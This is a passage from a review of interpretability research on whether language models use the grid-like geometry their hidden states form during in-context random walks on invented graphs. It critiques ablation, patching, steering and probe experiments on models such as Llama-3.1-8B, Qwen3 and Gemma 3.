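PCA recovers the whole grid even though similarity falls to zero beyond two steps, because mixing strengthens patterns that change gradually across the grid. In the random vectors, gradual and abrupt patterns are about equally strong. If a pattern's values rise steadily from left to right, the average of a word's four neighbours equals the word's own value away from the edges, so adding that average doubles the pattern there. In a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the neighbours' average is the opposite of the word's own value, so adding it cancels the pattern. After mixing, the strongest patterns (apart from a constant, which PCA removes) are gradual changes across and down the grid, which serve as its two coordinates.

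The model's individual states also fit this account. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its state tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

Arditi acknowledges several gaps. A real attention head adds only part of the previous word's state, because it first passes the state through a matrix that keeps a limited number of directions, and a real network mixes information over many heads and layers. The toy model also doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, and the researchers average over a window of fixed size, so a single round of mixing should produce the grid almost as soon as the window is full. Arditi suggests that *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), which models mixing across both layers and context, may give a more complete explanation.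 The argument also covers only a task that copying pairs of words can solve. Tasks with hierarchical or context-dependent structure may need more than an induction circuit.

### Removing the map

Neither Park and colleagues nor Arditi tested what happens when the directions that hold the grid are removed. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) repeated the experiment on the original grid and several new graphs, then removed those directions. Ransome removed three directions, which together captured 93.3% of the variation among the PCA planes from ten different walks on the same layout.

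| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| The three grid directions | 69.5% |
| 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Those heads and the grid directions | 20% |

Ransome puts chance at 18.8%, the share of the 16 words that are neighbours of a typical word. But a random walk visits well-connected words more often, so guessing every word equally often would score 19.8%. The last row is therefore at chance. Removing the directions still lowers the score after the heads are removed, so Ransome concludes that the geometry is not merely a by-product. He considers it an important part of how these heads contribute to the predictions, but not the only part.

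The loss of 20 points shows that the model uses something along these directions, but it may not use them as a map. By construction, they are the directions along which the 16 words differ most, so removing them also makes the words harder to tell apart. They may also contain part of the information that a word came after "apple", which an induction circuit needs for copying. The random control can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason as in the studies of object concepts. A fairer control would remove the three directions along which the same words differ most in a shuffled list.

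Another of Ransome's results supports neighbour mixing. When he rearranged the same 16 words on the grid, the plane that held the grid changed almost completely. We would expect this if each word's state contains a mixture of its neighbours. If the model instead placed the words on a general-purpose map, the plane could have stayed the same.

### Two graphs at once

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) arranged the same 16 words both as a grid and as a ring, and gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between stretches of about 100 tokens from each. When a prompt contained equal amounts of both, PCA showed the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular planes. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a circuit that only collects local transitions would have blended the two into one structure.

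PCA always returns perpendicular directions, so finding the grid and the ring in perpendicular directions is no evidence that the model keeps separate maps of them. Neighbour mixing could also produce both structures. Half of a word's neighbours would come from the grid and half from the ring. If a pattern changes gradually across the grid but looks random on the ring, the neighbours' average would be about half the word's own value. Adding that average to the word's own value would multiply the pattern by about 1.5. The same would be true of a gradual pattern on the ring, while most other patterns would gain less. Both structures could then stand out in the plot without the model keeping two maps. A simulation with random vectors could easily test this.

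The researchers also found that the model needed more context to follow the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a bias against complex structures, since the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16. But copying might produce the same difference, because a random walk of 480 steps would cross each link about 10 times in each direction on the grid and about 15 times on the ring.

In their first intervention, they took two prompts that ended on the same word, one from a grid walk and one from a ring walk, and patched the last hidden state from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. They measured how much the model favoured the word's grid neighbours over its ring neighbours. Patching at layer 16 moved this preference 60% of the way to its value in the grid prompt, compared with 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30.

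The 99% figure has the same weakness as Tang and colleagues' results, because both came from layer 30 of 32, close to the output. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also looked at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. From layer 26 onward, patching also shifted predictions toward these neighbours, which they take as evidence that the model was not just replaying transitions. However, the patched state came from a 1,400-token walk on the grid, which would have used each transition about 29 times. An induction circuit could have copied the neighbours from that walk, and the patch would then have carried them over. A stricter test would use a walk that never crosses one of the grid's links. A model with a map of the grid might still give the missing neighbour some probability, which copying alone would not explain.

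The second intervention added a vector to the model's states in new ring prompts. To make the vector, they averaged the final states over 1,000 walks on each graph, subtracted the ring average from the grid average, and multiplied the difference by five. Adding it moved the preference 45% of the way towards the grid, while a random vector of the same length and a vector made with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The same vector works for many different final words, so it can't simply contain one word's neighbours. But it may have weakened the model's preference for the ring without making it follow the grid, because if the model prefers each graph about as strongly in that graph's own prompts, moving 50% of the way would leave it with no preference. The vector also had much less effect on neighbours that the ring prompt had not shown.

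Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inferred structure work together. Their results fit this conclusion, but most would also fit copying alone.

### A map the model cannot apply

A task that copying cannot solve is a better test of whether a model uses a map. Lepori and colleagues gave walks on grids and lines, with words as the nodes, to Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. As before, the hidden states came to reflect the graph. The researchers then tested whether the models could use this structure.

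The first test only delays the prediction. In one condition, the walk begins the model's own response, so the next word follows immediately. In the other, the walk is in the user's message and the model has to name a valid next word in its reply, so several formatting tokens come before that word. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first condition but struggled in the second, even with longer walks, although the geometry was about equally good in both.

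Induction circuits would explain this pattern well. They match the current token to its earlier occurrences, and after the delay, the current token is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk. A map stored in the words' hidden states would still have been available to later tokens.

The second test, adaptive world modelling, requires the model to use the map for a new task. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and the model must apply the rule to a new word. If one column reads "apple", "bird", "sand", "math" from top to bottom, this rule pairs "apple" with "sand" and "bird" with "math". The model has to work out these pairs from steps between neighbours. The open models did poorly, and their best grid results, about 40%, were on the 4 by 4 grid.

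Even that figure is close to what a model could get by elimination. On a 4 by 4 grid, the two-step rule divides the 16 words into eight separate pairs. Six examples and the query use up 13 words, which leaves three possible answers, so a random choice would be right 33% of the time. For the one-step rule, picking any word that appeared next to the query in the walk would also score 33%.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had failed because they could not infer or apply the rule. When the researchers replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. So the models could often infer and apply the rule when given the coordinates.

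The words' hidden states reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests what went wrong. Neighbour mixing would produce this difference. If the geometry comes from the word before each token, it will not carry over to the examples, where a word no longer follows one of its neighbours.

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which could reason in text before answering. These did better than the open models on lines of words, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given coordinates, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule concerned positions on it, improved their answers, but they still made errors.

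Written reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse when the researchers limited its reasoning to 128 tokens, while Flash sometimes improved greatly with no reasoning. Nobody outside Google can examine these models' hidden states, so it's unclear whether the models lacked a usable map or wrote down a faulty one.

### What demonstrations change

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones can do much better with help. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of two-step task but put up to 32 complete demonstrations before it. Each demonstration contained its own walk, examples of the rule and an answer. Because the words were in new positions each time, the model could not copy the answer from a demonstration, but it could learn that the rule was related to the walk. Accuracy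 improved in all nine models tested, and in the Qwen3 models it improved even when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape.

Three of the nine were recent closed models: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers turned off reasoning for GPT and Qwen, set it to its lowest level for Gemini, and required an immediate answer. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80%.

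Part of the gain comes from elimination, because demonstrations teach a model that the answer is a word the examples have not used. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroyed the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The closed models did much worse than before, so they were evidently using the order of the words. Larger models also chose correctly among the three remaining words far more often than the one third expected from guessing.

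However, a model could score well without a complete map. On a 4 by 4 grid, eliminating 13 words leaves three. The right answer is always two steps from the query, and the other two words usually are not. A model that picked a remaining word two steps from the query would be right about 80% of the time, without inferring the rule's direction. It would still have to combine two links from the walk, which takes more than copying once.

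Matsutani and colleagues then examined the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a probe to find a few directions (two for most graphs) along which words that are neighbours in the graph lie close together. The probe recovered the graph about equally well with and without demonstrations. However, probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, so the demonstrations changed which directions encode the graph. Demonstrations also made the hidden states of the words in the examples reflect the graph better, which reverses the weakness that Lepori and colleagues had found.

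To test whether the model uses the graph, the researchers replaced each word's component along the probe's directions with the average over all the words. They repeated this with new probes up to 20 times, since other directions might still contain the graph. As a control, they made equally large changes along random directions perpendicular to the probe's. This control is stricter than the random subspaces in the studies of object concepts, where the edits differed greatly in size. The table shows how much the correct answer's log-probability fell on the 4 by 4 grid.

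| Model | Graph removed, no demonstrations | Random change, no demonstrations | Graph removed, 16 demonstrations | Random change, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Removing the graph became more harmful relative to the random change in all 15 comparisons across the three models and five graphs, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the models rely more on the map.

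Most of that change comes from the control. Adding demonstrations reduced the damage from the random change in all 15 comparisons, but increased the damage from removing the graph in only eight. The researchers' reasoning still has some force, because if demonstrations make answers more robust in general, removing the graph should have become less harmful too. In about half of the comparisons, it did not. But the effects are small: a loss of 0.106 leaves the correct answer with 90% of its original probability. Without demonstrations, the random change did more damage than removing the graph in 14 of the 15 comparisons, so it is not a neutral baseline. The experiment therefore provides only modest evidence that these models use the map, and it did not include the closed models, which performed best.

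### From invented graphs to learned concepts

Researchers know the exact structure of an invented graph, unlike that of a set of real concepts, and the model can't have learned it in training. This makes it easier to see that orderly geometry can arise for reasons unrelated to its use, as it does in Arditi's toy model, which makes no predictions.

His explanation does not apply to the arrangement of objects that Xu and colleagues found. They recorded the model's state for each object in a separate prompt, always at the arrow, so RAISIN and CREPE never followed one another. They also did not average over many occurrences of a word. But the arrangement could still be a similar side effect. If attention heads bring the words of a description to the arrow, two descriptions that share words will produce similar states there, whether or not any later layer uses the similarity.

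Failures on invented graphs do not carry over directly to familiar concepts either. Training gives a model's later layers many opportunities to learn to use the relations between familiar objects, whereas an invented grid first appears in the prompt. Park and colleagues showed that a model can represent the two kinds of structure differently by placing the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The natural order of the week still occupied the first two principal components of the hidden states, and the invented ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted the invented order well, so the most prominent structure in its hidden states was not the one it needed for the task.

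For object concepts, interventions have made the model answer with a chosen word, which is better evidence of use than most graph experiments provide. But Xu and colleagues looked for that effect only in the task that had produced the arrangement. Lepori and colleagues' second test could be adapted to object concepts with a prompt that identifies several objects by description alone and then asks which two are most alike. If moving one object's state within the subspace changed the model's choice in the way expected from the arrangement, the model would be using the relations between the concepts and not just a separate code for each one.
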